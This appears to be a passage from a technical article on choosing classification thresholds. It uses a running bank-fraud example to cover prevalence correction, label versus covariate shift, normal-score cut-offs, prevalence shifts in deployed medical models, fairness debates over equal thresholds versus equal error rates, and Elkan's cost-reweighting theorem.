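The formula also requires the correct b, the prevalence that the model's probabilities currently reflect. For a model trained on a representative sample, b is the share of positives in that sample. But researchers often collect equal numbers of positives and negatives. The blog post *Horses or Zebras?* compares this to training a model on equal numbers of horses and zebras and then using it where nearly every animal is a horse. If a medical test gives a patient a 90% probability of disease in such a sample, the probability in a population with a prevalence of 1% is only 8.3%. Elkan recommends a half-and-half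 training set when the eventual prevalence is unknown. The prior odds are then 1, so the model's odds estimate the likelihood ratio, and the user can multiply them by whatever prior odds turn out to apply.

Jev has no training set for the user's task, so it has no obvious b. Iqbal and colleagues set b to its average prediction on unlabelled examples, which they call its implicit prior. They reason that if a model's probabilities are calibrated, their average equals the prevalence. On one dataset of customer requests, the average was close to the true class frequencies for every untrained model they tested. On financial sentiment it was far off, because the models were biased towards some labels. Any bank with labelled data can make the same comparison. If its model's probabilities average 3% on a batch with 1% fraud, they are not calibrated for that batch, and using 1% as b in the formula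 would be a mistake.

Taking logarithms of the odds formula turns the multiplication into an addition, so the correction shifts every case's log-odds by the same amount, here down by ln 11, or about 2.4. *Horses or Zebras?* notes that in a well-specified logistic regression this shift changes only the intercept (the constant term), and that moving the decision threshold instead has the same effect. The weight on the score is 2 in the running example, whatever the prevalence.

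If prevalence changes differently in different groups, each group needs its own correction. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) therefore derives the formula separately for each group. Suppose fraud doubles from 1% to 2% in one country and stays at 1% in another of the same size. A single correction for the overall rise to 1.5% would be too small for the first country and would overstate the risk of customers in the second by about 50%.

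### More fraud or different fraud

Theorem 2 assumes that the prevalence changes but the distribution of features within each class does not. Researchers call this label shift, or prior probability shift. Tasche considers the assumption appropriate when belonging to a class causes the features. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of diseases, which cause symptoms. In a pandemic many more people are ill, but each ill person may be as likely to have a cough or fever as before. A wave of card fraud could also be a case of label shift if more criminals start using the same methods.

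The direction of cause and effect matters because prevalence can also change when the mix of features changes. Suppose 0.5% of a bank's domestic payments and 5.5% of its foreign payments are fraudulent. If 90% of payments are domestic, the prevalence is 1%. The bank then expands abroad until half of its payments are foreign, and the prevalence rises to 3%, although the fraud rate within each group stays the same. If the model uses the country as a feature and its probabilities were correct before the expansion, they are still correct. Researchers call this covariate shift, which means that the mix of features changes but the probability of each class given the features does not.

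Applying Theorem 2 here would count the change twice. It would raise the estimated probability of fraud from 5.5% to 15% for a foreign payment, and from 2% to 5.9% for a payment whose true probability is 2%, which is enough to flag it. So a bank that only knows its prevalence has tripled can't tell whether to move its cut-off. To find out, it could check recent payments whose true class it has since learned. Under covariate shift, payments that the model rated at 2% should still turn out to be fraudulent 2% of the time. Under label shift, fraudulent and legitimate payments should each have the same distribution of scores as before. Real changes are often a mixture of the two.

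Flores and colleagues use arrows to show the same distinction. Under label shift, the population determines how common a disease is, and the disease determines the features. In the other case, the population determines the features, and these lead to the outcome. They note that the outcome in this second case is often a future event, such as death or relapse, and that predicting it requires other methods. A diagnosis and a prognosis based on the same blood test can therefore need different methods when the population changes.

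Even if the class causes the features, the mix of cases within it has to stay the same. "Ill" covers people with mild symptoms and people in intensive care, and "fraud" covers crude attempts and careful ones. Suppose the prevalence stays at 1%, but half of the frauds become subtler and their scores now center on 1 instead of 2. Theorem 2 would leave the cut-off unchanged, because the prevalence is the same. But the true probability of fraud at a score of 2 has fallen from 7% to 5.7%. If the bank keeps the previous best cut-off of 1.80, it now misses 60% of frauds instead of 42%. Moving to the new best cut-off, 1.89, saves only about 4 on a total cost of about 1,560, because the model has become worse at telling the classes apart and changing the threshold can do very little about that.

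A similar problem affects diagnostic tests developed on equal numbers of sick and healthy people. Correcting for the prevalence is easy. But if the sick people were hospital patients with advanced disease, the test will look better at detecting the disease than it is in a general practice, where most cases are early, and no value of b can correct for that difference.

The theorem needs slightly less than label shift. Its proof relies only on the ratio e being the same in the old and new populations for every payment, so the features within each class can change as long as this ratio doesn't. Tasche calls this an "invariant density ratio". He constructs an example in which both classes lose their bell shape but the ratio keeps its old value at every score. Theorem 2 still holds there, although the error rates at a given cut-off can change. In a real fraud system, legitimate payments and frauds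 are unlikely to change in a way that preserves the ratio.

### A formula for normal scores

If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ, the best cut-off has an exact formula. Call the means μ0 for negatives and μ1 for positives, with μ1 the larger. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio at a score s is

[(s − μ0)² − (s − μ1)²] / 2σ².

The s² terms cancel, which leaves

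(μ1 − μ0)(s − midpoint) / σ²,

where the midpoint is (μ0 + μ1)/2. The best cut-off is the score at which this equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that the bank requires:

cut-off = midpoint + σ²/(μ1 − μ0) × ln[(1 − π)c_FP / (π c_FN)].

Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the same result in psychology's notation. When the score is measured in standard deviations from the midpoint, the cut-off is ln β / d′, where β is the required likelihood ratio.

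In the running example the midpoint is 1 and σ²/(μ1 − μ0) is 1/2. For three prevalences, the formula gives:

| Prevalence | Required likelihood ratio | Best cut-off | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Flagged out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.60 | 27% | 8% | 3,385 |
| 1% | 4.95 | 1.80 | 3.6% | 42% | 414 |
| 0.1% | 49.95 | 2.96 | 0.16% | 83% | 17 |

The model and the costs are the same in every row. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the best the bank can do with this model is to miss 83% of frauds, even though each one costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. There are only 10 frauds in the batch. Just below a score of 2.96, the bank would have to flag more than 20 legitimate payments for each extra fraud it caught, so it is cheaper to let those frauds through. (Keeping the cut-off for one prevalence when another applies can be expensive.)

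At a prevalence of 1%, the total cost of the batch is about 1,197 with the best cut-off and 1,891 with the halfway cut-off of 1. The halfway cut-off would be best at a prevalence of 4.8%, where the odds against fraud are 20 to 1 and cancel the cost ratio.

The logarithm splits the formula into a part for prevalence and a part for costs, which Locke and Robinson describe as additive. At a prevalence of 1%, the odds against fraud are 99, and half the logarithm of 99 is 2.30. The cost ratio is 20, and half its logarithm is 1.50. The cut-off is therefore 1 + 2.30 − 1.50 = 1.80. The rarity of fraud raises the cut-off above the midpoint of 1, and the high cost of missing a fraud offsets most of that increase. When positives are rare, making them ten times rarer raises the cut-off by about 1.15, and making a miss ten times as costly lowers it by the same amount.

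Without the cost term, the formula gives the cut-off with the fewest errors. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) derive this version in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* and warn that a cut-off is optimal only for a particular goal. For the bank, the most accurate cut-off at a prevalence of 1% is 3.30. With it, the bank misclassifies only 95 of the 10,000 payments but misses 90% of the frauds. At its real costs, the bank loses 1,810, about 50% more than with the cut-off of 1.80.

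The logarithm also makes the cut-off respond unevenly to costs. If a missed fraud costs 10 instead of 20, the best cut-off at 1% prevalence rises by 0.35. If it costs 30, the cut-off falls by only 0.20. Lynn and colleagues found the same thing in their cycling example, where getting caught in heavy rain is worse than in light rain. The best cut-off for the average cost of getting wet is not the average of the best cut-offs for light and heavy rain. A bank that is unsure of a cost should therefore average the cost first and then calculate one cut-off, provided that the uncertain cost is unrelated to the score.

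People tend to move their cut-offs in the right direction but not far enough. Locke and Robinson reanalyzed an experiment in which people told a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for correctly identifying the high one. The tones were easy to tell apart (d′ was about 3.5). The formula puts the best cut-off at ln(1/4)/3.5, or 0.4 standard deviations below the midpoint, which favors answering "high". Healthy volunteers averaged only 0.13 below it. People with anxiety or low mood averaged 0.05 above it, so they slightly favored the less rewarding answer. Researchers call this tendency to stay near the midpoint "conservatism", and Locke and Robinson say it is common in healthy people too. The rats and pigeons did better, but they had far more practice than people usually get in a laboratory. The rats typically spent 10 sessions of around 500 trials on each condition.

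### How far apart the classes are

The term for prevalence and costs is divided by the gap between the means. If the classes are far apart, the score is strong evidence, and the bank needs to move only a little from the midpoint to reach the required likelihood ratio. If they are close together, each step along the score scale is weak evidence, and the bank has to go a long way before a payment looks suspicious enough. The following figures use the running example's costs and a prevalence of 1%, with the mean score for legitimate payments fixed at 0:

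| Gap between means (d′) | Best cut-off | Distance above midpoint | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.45 | 3.20 | 0.03% | 99.8% | 2,000 |
| 1 | 2.10 | 1.60 | 1.8% | 86% | 1,905 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 3.6% | 42% | 1,197 |
| 3 | 2.03 | 0.53 | 2.1% | 17% | 542 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 0.40 | 0.8% | 5.5% | 191 |

Flagging nobody costs the bank 2,000 units. With a gap of 1, the model has an AUC of 0.76, which would look respectable in many papers, but even at the best cut-off it saves less than 5% of that cost. It still misses 86% of frauds there, and lowering the cut-off to catch more would increase the bank's losses. To reduce them, the bank needs better features or a better model. With a gap of 0.5, the model saves less than 1 unit in total.

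As the model improves, the cut-off first falls and then rises, because the midpoint moves to the right while the cut-off's distance from it shrinks. So a bank that replaces its model can't reuse the old cut-off, and it can't tell whether the new one should be higher or lower just from knowing that the new model is better.

If the scores of frauds and legitimate payments are normally distributed with equal spread, some score is always high enough to justify a flag, however rare fraud is. This no longer holds if the bank buys a system that reports only whether a payment scores above 1. Its alarm goes off for 84% of frauds and 16% of legitimate payments, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 5.3. At a prevalence of 1% the required ratio is 4.95, so acting on the alarm is only just worthwhile, which is why the halfway cut-off saved only about 5%. Below a prevalence of 0.93%, the bank would do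 better to ignore every alarm. At 0.1%, acting on them would cost about 1,617, compared with 200 for flagging nobody.

### When one class is more spread out

The s² terms canceled in the formula for normal scores because both classes had the same standard deviation. Maniscalco and colleagues call this a standard assumption and make it for simplicity. If the standard deviations are σ0 for negatives and σ1 for positives, the bank should flag a payment when

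ln(σ0/σ1) + (s − μ0)²/2σ0² − (s − μ1)²/2σ1² > ln[(1 − π)c_FP / (π c_FN)].

This is a quadratic inequality in s, so it can have two solutions, one or none. Suppose legitimate scores still have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and fraud scores still have mean 2, but their standard deviation varies:

| Standard deviation of fraud scores | Flag at 10% prevalence | Flag at 1% | Flag at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
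| 0.5 | Between 1.00 and 4.33 | Between 1.58 and 3.75 | Nothing |
| 1 | Above 0.60 | Above 1.80 | Above 2.96 |
| 2 | Above 0.56 or below −1.89 | Above 2.14 or below −3.48 | Above 3.08 or below −4.42 |

When the scores of frauds vary more than those of legitimate payments, frauds are relatively common at both ends of the scale. This could happen if some criminals imitate ordinary customers so carefully that their payments look too ordinary. The best rule then has two cut-offs and flags both extremes. If the frauds all come from one piece of software and look alike, their scores bunch together. A payment with an extremely high score is then more likely to be an odd but legitimate purchase, so the bank should flag only a band in the middle.

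In the bunched case, the likelihood ratio never exceeds 28.8, so no score justifies a flag when prevalence is below about 0.17%. In the widely spread case, the ratio never drops below about 0.26, so the bank should flag everything when prevalence is above 16%.

A single cut-off is a compromise in these cases, though often a good one. With a standard deviation of 2 and a prevalence of 1%, adding the lower cut-off of −3.48 catches about one extra fraud in every three batches of 10,000 payments and saves around 4 per batch, out of a cost of more than 1,200. The lower cut-off is more useful at a prevalence of 10%, where the best single cut-off costs about 7,305 and also flagging scores below −1.89 saves about 250, or 3.5%. These savings depend on the far tails of the curves being exactly normal, which is hard to check with so few payments there. A bank would want to see real frauds with very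 low scores before it started stopping the customers with the lowest scores.

Classes can also overlap in more complicated ways. In two of the conditions that de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues designed, the sounds of the two categories alternated along the scale, so that one sound was on the wrong side of the boundary. A subject with very precise hearing would do best by switching answers three times along the scale. But the sounds in their design were so easy to confuse that the scaled curves still cross only once, and no rule does better than a single cut-off.

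In all these cases a single cut-off on the likelihood ratio is still optimal, because the rule at the start of the section doesn't depend on the shape of the curves. Two cut-offs on the score appear only when a higher score no longer always means more evidence of fraud. If the bank has enough labelled payments, it can estimate the probability of fraud at each score, letting the estimate fall as well as rise with the score, and flag every payment whose probability is above p*.

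## Why one threshold gives different error rates in different populations

Banks usually set a cut-off and leave it in place while the customers and the criminals change. If fraud becomes rarer but the score distributions of fraudulent and legitimate cases stay the same, the false-positive and false-negative rates also stay the same, but precision and total cost change. If those distributions change, so do the error rates. Two groups of customers can have different error rates at the same cut-off even when fraud is equally common in both and every score is a correct probability.

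### When only the prevalence changes

Suppose the bank in the running example set its cut-off at 0.60 when 10% of payments were fraudulent, which was the best choice at the time. Prevalence then falls to 1% and nobody touches the cut-off. The bank still flags 27% of legitimate payments and misses 8% of frauds, but the sizes of the two classes have changed:

| Prevalence | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Legitimate payments flagged | Precision | Total cost |
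|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 919 | 81 | 2,466 | 27% | about 4,080 |
| 1% | 92 | 8 | 2,713 | 3.3% | about 2,870 |

The bank is now losing 870 more than it would with the model switched off, since flagging nobody would cost 2,000. The best cut-off would cost 1,197. A manager who watches only the total cost might miss this, because the total has fallen.

Bayes' rule gives the precision at any prevalence:

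odds that a flagged case is positive = prior odds × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate).

At a cut-off of 0.60, the ratio in brackets is about 3.4 whatever the prevalence. The prior odds fall by a factor of 11, so the odds that a flagged payment is fraudulent fall by the same factor.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If the prevalence of fraud rises from 1% to 10% and the bank keeps the cut-off of 1.80 that suited the lower prevalence, precision increases from 14% to 64%, so the people reviewing the alerts will think the system has improved. But the bank misses 421 of the 1,000 frauds and loses about 8,740, more than twice what it would lose at the best cut-off.

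In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) produced this effect by resampling test images. They trained neural networks on 30 medical imaging tasks, then changed the test sets until the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Although the networks stayed the same, F1 scores differed by as much as 0.46 from those on the balanced development data. Thresholds tuned on the development data were no longer the best ones, and recalibrating for the new prevalence reduced the expected cost of the decisions by 25% on average. Recalibration seems to be rare in practice, as only one of 53 published studies that used the same datasets mentioned it.

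A classifier's precision can fall sharply when positives become rarer, even if it still catches the same share of them. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on RARE25, a competition to detect early cancerous changes in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. The organizers measured each system's precision at the cut-off where it caught 90% of the positive images. On the full test set, where 12% of about 26,400 images were positive, the winner's precision was 32%. The organizers then resampled the positives to leave one for every 100 normal images, which is closer to routine surveillance. The winner's precision dropped to 3.5%, or about 28 false alarms for each real finding, and no team reached 4%.

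The odds formula accounts for nearly all of this drop. On the full test set, a classifier that catches 90% of positives with a precision of 32% has a false-positive rate of about 27%. With one positive per 100 normal images, the same true-positive and false-positive rates give a precision of 3.3%.

The winner's AUC was 0.92, the same as in the running example. If its score distributions also had the same shape, catching 90% of positives would minimize total cost on the full test set only if a miss cost about 13 times as much as a false alarm. At one positive per 100 normal images, a miss would have to cost about 175 times as much. An organization that fixes its true-positive rate is therefore implicitly choosing a cost ratio that changes with prevalence.

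### When the scores change

A software update could raise every score, for example by changing how the bank records a missing address. Or the bank could take on customers with more varied habits, so that legitimate scores spread out around the same average. The following figures keep the prevalence at 1% and the cut-off at 1.80:

| What changes | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Precision | Total cost |
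|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6% | 42% | 14% | 1,197 |
| Every score rises by 0.4 | 8.1% | 27% | 8% | 1,348 |
| The standard deviation of legitimate scores rises to 1.25 | 7.5% | 42% | 7% | 1,583 |

Adding 0.4 to every score leaves the payments in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.92. The bank has moved to a different point on the same ROC curve, as if it had lowered its cut-off to 1.40. Someone who monitors only the AUC will not notice that the number of flagged payments has risen from 414 to about 870. Raising the cut-off to 2.20 would flag the same payments as before.

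The wider spread roughly doubles the false alarms without catching any more frauds. The AUC falls only from 0.92 to 0.89, but the best single cut-off would now save less than 50 of the 1,583.

In *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection*, Gheyi, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) found evidence that both scores and prevalence changed. They used Jev, the commercial model that Iqbal and colleagues tested, to find questionable settings in the files that automate building and testing software on GitHub. Half of the 1,710 benchmark cases were positive. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev caught 72.5% of the positives and flagged 9.5% of the negatives, for a precision of 88%. The researchers calculated that the same rates would give a precision of about 46% at a prevalence of 10%.

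That calculation assumes that the rates carry over to new data, but they changed on 46 files from an earlier study, where 31.5% of the cases were positive. Precision was 71.7%, rather than the 77.9% predicted from the benchmark rates, because the false-positive rate had risen to 14.9%.

The true-positive rate had risen too, to 81.8%. This looks like the first kind of change in the table, with higher scores in both classes. If the scores in each class were normal with equal spread, d′ would be about 1.9 on both sets of data, and the scores on the outside files would be about 0.3 standard deviations higher relative to the cut-off. Jev may therefore have separated the classes equally well on both sets. The comparison is rough because the mix of defects was different and the benchmark contained only cases where human annotators had agreed with an existing detection program, which may have made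 the benchmark easier.

Gheyi and colleagues found that a cut-off tuned on the benchmark did worse than the default on files from outside it. On the benchmark, where half of the cases were positive, a cut-off of 0.26 gave the best F1 score. On the outside files, that cut-off caught more positives than the default but lost more in precision than it gained in recall, and F1 fell from 76% to about 73%.

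Hospitals had a more urgent version of this problem in spring 2020. The Epic Sepsis Model scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts it would generate at a fixed threshold of 6. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused its alerts that April after nurses reported too many of them.

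Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That could raise the share of patients with alerts even if nobody's score changed. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have come from 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new kinds of patients or from higher scores.

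These figures don't show whether the extra alerts were wrong, because Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy. Many could have been right. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) found sepsis caused by the virus in 28% of COVID-positive hospital stays at five Massachusetts hospitals. A count of alerts includes both true and false ones, so it can't show whether more patients had sepsis or patients without it scored higher, though either could overwhelm nurses.

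The population can change even during a single hospital stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospitalizations, 3.3% of them with sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the model detected 62% of the sepsis cases, with six false alerts for every true one. But 13.6% of its predictions in the first two hours triggered an alert, compared with 1.7 to 2.9% later. Since 72% of the sepsis cases also occurred within the first 12 hours, the overall precision is an average over hours with very different risks.

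### When calibrated risks spread differently

Now suppose that nothing has changed and no score is wrong. A bank has two groups of 1,000 customers, and 100 customers in each group are fraudsters. Its scores are calibrated in both groups, and it flags anyone whose probability of fraud is above 5%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of fraud | 500 customers at 2%, 500 at 18% | 500 customers at 8%, 500 at 12% |
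| Customers flagged | 500 | 1,000 |
| False-positive rate | 410 of 900, or 46% | 900 of 900, or 100% |
| False-negative rate | 10 of 100, or 10% | 0% |
| Precision | 18% | 10% |

The bank applies the same threshold to everyone, but it flags every honest customer in group B and fewer than half of those in group A. This happens because the risks in group B all lie above the threshold, while those in group A lie on both sides of it.

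Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The "margin" is the threshold, and the bank treats people equally at the margin if it flags everyone at the same probability of fraud. Error rates and precision are averages that also include people far from the margin, so they depend on how risk is distributed as well as on the threshold.

The problem came up in tests for discrimination by people before it did in machine learning. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give the example of police officers who search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. White drivers have a chance of either 1% or 75%, and black drivers either 1% or 50%. Searches then succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% of the time for black drivers. The officers apply the same 10% threshold to both groups,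 but under a common test, the lower success rate would suggest that they search black drivers on weaker evidence.

The averages can also suggest bias against the wrong group. In another example from Simoiu and colleagues, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Both comparisons suggest bias against red drivers. The figures fit thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, which would be biased against red drivers. But if the risks of blue drivers are more spread out, the figures fit equally well with thresholds of 30% for red and 25% for blue, which would be biased against blue drivers. Simoiu and colleagues therefore built a statistical model that estimates the thresholds and the spread of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that comparing success rates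 can mislead in practice too.

### Equal error rates or equal thresholds?

The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that in Broward County, Florida, COMPAS had a higher false-positive rate for black defendants and a higher false-negative rate for white ones, and concluded that it was biased. Its developers answered that the "high risk" and "low risk" labels were each about as likely to be right for black defendants as for white ones. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) review the dispute in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* and reject both sides' measures because all of them are infra-marginal, meaning that they average over people far from the threshold as well as those near it.

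The odds formula for precision shows how both sides could have their numbers right. If two groups differ in prevalence and an imperfect classifier has the same precision in both, at least one of its error rates must differ between them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a worked example in which prevalence is 50% in one group and 30% in the other, and the scores are calibrated in both. With a common threshold of 0.50, precision is similar, at 73% and 69%, but the false-positive rates are 27% and 9%, and the false-negative rates are 28% and 53%.

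Corbett-Davies and Goel argue for equal thresholds. They suppose that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which sets the threshold for detention at a 25% risk. In the Broward County data, 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violence. Under that trade-off, the best way to equalize the false-positive rates is to use a threshold of 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these two figures in the reverse order, but its discussion, in which white defendants face the stricter rule, only makes sense in this order.) The court would then detain white defendants with a risk of 18% and release black defendants with a risk of 30%. They argue that the extra victims would mostly live in black communities, because most victims of violent crime know the person who commits it.

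In medicine, the case for equal thresholds is stronger still. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that popular fairness rules can harm the groups they are supposed to protect. For example, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans have diabetes. If doctors test everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, the researchers calculate a false-positive rate of 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for White Americans. Testing the same share of each group would require a threshold of about 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for White Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a worthwhile test, and some White Americans would have a test that wasn't worthwhile. Nobody would gain, because the same patient bears the burden of the test and gets its benefit. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that for almost every combination of risk distributions, the policy with the highest expected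 benefit has unequal false-positive rates.

Detention is different because the person harmed by a false positive is not the one who benefits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues for equal false-positive rates here because a false positive means jailing someone who would not have offended, and due process is concerned with exactly that person. Using the same threshold for everyone may not reassure an innocent defendant.

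If the bank raises the threshold for group B to 10%, the group's false-positive rate falls to 49%, close to group A's 46%. This spares 460 honest customers a false alarm, but 40 more frauds get through. With a cost ratio of 20, the total cost for group B rises from 900 to 1,240. Someone who still prefers this policy may think that false alarms cost more than the bank assumes, but that would justify a higher threshold for group A as well. A separate threshold for group B needs another reason, such as false alarms doing more harm there. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that unequal costs could justify separate thresholds.

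A better objection to equal thresholds is that the scores may rest on less information for one group than for another. Suppose group B has the same true risks as group A, with half of its customers at 2% and half at 18%, but the bank knows less about them. Of the customers it scores at 8%, 37.5% have a true risk of 18% and the rest 2%. Of those it scores at 12%, 62.5% have a true risk of 18% and the rest 2%. Both scores are perfectly calibrated. With better data, the bank would flag 410 honest customers in group B instead of 900, so it flags 490 of them only because it lacks that data.

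This can also happen deliberately. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores loan applicants only by their neighborhood and ignores their income and credit history. The scores could be calibrated for both races, yet the bank would still reject creditworthy black applicants who live in poor areas. A single threshold therefore does little to guarantee fairness when scores are built this way, or when the outcome data are biased. If police are more likely to arrest black people than white people for the same offense, a model trained on arrests will overstate black people's risk of offending, and a single threshold will flag them at a lower actual risk than white people.

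Some researchers have therefore argued that requiring equal false-positive rates would give designers a reason to collect better data on the group with more false alarms. This would work for the bank's group B, but the false-positive rate is an unreliable sign of poor information. If the bank's threshold were 15% instead of 5%, it would flag nobody in group B, so that group's false-positive rate would be zero, while group A's would still be 46%. Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same problem in the Broward County data, where the scores ranked black defendants about as well as white ones, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75. When they deliberately blurred the scores of black defendants, that group's false-positive rate fell, and it matched the rate for white defendants once the AUC was down to 0.57, barely better than chance.

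The false-positive rate can also fall without making anyone better off. Suppose a court detains 100 of 500 defendants who would not have reoffended, a rate of 20%. If the police then start arresting people for minor drug offenses, and the court releases 500 more low-risk defendants, none of whom would have reoffended, the rate falls to 10% even though the same 100 people are still in jail.

Equal error rates have a practical advantage if prevalence is likely to change. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, consider models whose internal representation of a case has the same distribution in every group, within each true class. They prove that such a model, which gives every group the same error rates at any cut-off, continues to do so if a disease becomes more common in only one group, provided that the cases within each class stay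 the same. Flagging rates that were equal before such a change would become unequal.

However, making the distributions match across groups can worsen a model in other ways. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, Parikh and colleagues reduced the gap in error rates between groups from 0.28 to 0.08, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.86, and the difference between the groups in how far average predictions were from actual outcomes grew from 0.02 to 0.15. They also warn about diseases that tend to be more severe in one group. Matching the distributions then requires the model to represent a severe case in that group the same way as a milder case in the other, so a doctor who reads the same score for two patients could be looking at quite different illnesses.

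## Building the costs into training: Elkan's reweighting theorem

So far the bank has trained its model without regard to costs and accounted for them only afterwards, through the threshold. It could instead build them into the training. This helps if the bank's software returns only a yes or a no, because there is no probability to compare with p*. Most learning algorithms are designed to minimize errors, which means flagging a payment when its probability of fraud exceeds 0.5. Elkan's Theorem 1 shows how to change the training set so that the same algorithm flags a payment when that probability exceeds p* instead.

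### The theorem and its proof

Let p0 be the threshold that the algorithm uses, usually 0.5. To make it decide as if its threshold were p*, the bank should multiply the number of negative training examples by

[p*/(1 − p*)] × [(1 − p0)/p0].

When p0 is 0.5, the second factor is 1. If correct decisions also cost nothing, the first factor is one divided by the cost ratio. So if the bank has 1,000 frauds and 9,000 legitimate payments to train on, and a missed fraud costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, it should keep all the frauds and 9,000/20 = 450 of the legitimate payments. Elkan notes that *Classification and Regression Trees*, a 1984 textbook by Leo Breiman and colleagues, already used this special case.

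Elkan warns that the proof is harder than the formula, but in odds it takes only a few lines. Multiplying the number of negatives by m divides the prior odds of fraud by m. Nothing changes within either class, so by Theorem 2 every payment's odds of fraud are also divided by m. The bank wants a payment whose true probability is exactly p* to come out at p0, which means

[p*/(1 − p*)] / m = p0/(1 − p0).

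Solving for m gives the formula. Dividing all the odds by the same number keeps the payments in the same order, so a payment on one side of p* ends up on the same side of p0.

In the example, a payment at the threshold has odds of 1 to 20. Dividing these odds by 1/20 makes them even, which is a probability of 0.5. If the scores follow the running example's bell curves, a model trained on the 1,450 remaining payments gives a probability of 0.5 at a score of 0.60, which is the best cut-off at a prevalence of 10%.

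The theorem is easy to apply in the wrong direction. Multiplying the number of legitimate payments by 20 would give 180,000 of them, and the algorithm would then flag only payments with at least a 95% chance of fraud. As a check, if misses cost more than false alarms, negatives should become scarcer relative to positives. Correct reweighting need not balance the classes, and in the example frauds end up as 69% of the training set.

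The theorem also assumes that the original training set has the same prevalence as the payments the bank will screen. If 10% of the training payments are frauds but only 1% of future payments will be, the prior odds of fraud are 11 times too high. The bank has to multiply the number of negatives by 11/20 instead of 1/20, so it should keep 4,950. It should change only the training set, because costs measured on a test set with 69% fraud would be meaningless.

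### Weighting, duplicating and deleting

If the algorithm accepts weights, the bank can keep all 9,000 legitimate payments and count each error on them as 1/20 of an error. Otherwise it has to undersample, which deletes examples from one class, or oversample, which duplicates examples in the other. Including every fraud 20 times has the same effect on the odds as keeping one legitimate payment in 20. Elkan states the theorem in terms of negatives because positives are usually rare, and a bank with few frauds would not want to discard any.

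Deleting negatives must not change their mix, because the proof assumes that the distribution within each class stays the same. Suppose 900 of the 9,000 legitimate payments are foreign, compared with 800 of the 1,000 frauds. A domestic payment then has a 2.4% chance of being fraud (200 out of 8,300), so the bank should let it through. Random deletion leaves about 45 foreign and 405 domestic legitimate payments, and the model gives domestic payments a 33% chance of fraud, which is below the 0.5 threshold. But an engineer might keep the legitimate payments that look most like fraud, to train the model on harder examples. If 350 foreign and 100 domestic ones remain, the model gives domestic payments a 67% chance of fraud and flags them all. The bank would pay for 8,100 false alarms to avoid 4,000 in fraud losses.

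The popular method SMOTE breaks the same rule for the positives. It creates artificial positives between real ones, which changes the distribution of features within the class. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) notes that on medical records this can produce patients who could not exist. In one of its tests, on undiagnosed diabetes, SMOTE reduced the AUC of AutoGluon, a system that combines several models, from 0.84 to 0.73. Random undersampling left it at 0.84.

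### When every case has its own cost

Bianca Zadrozny, John Langford and Naoki Abe extended the idea in 2003 to costs that vary from case to case. They weighted each training example by the cost of misclassifying it. If an example with a cost of 30 appears 30 times in a new training set, a mistake on it counts as 30 errors. The number of errors on the new set then equals the total cost on the original, so an algorithm that minimizes the errors also minimizes the cost. If the only costs are 1 and 20, this rule is Theorem 1 with p0 at 0.5.

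Each example's weight is the cost of the wrong action minus the cost of the right one. If handling costs €10, as before, and a missed fraud costs its amount, a €1,000 fraud has a weight of 990 and a legitimate payment has a weight of 10. A €5 fraud costs less to let through than to handle, so it should be labelled "let through", with a weight of 5. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) get both label and weight from one number, the reward of one action minus the reward of the other. They use its sign as the label and its size as the weight.

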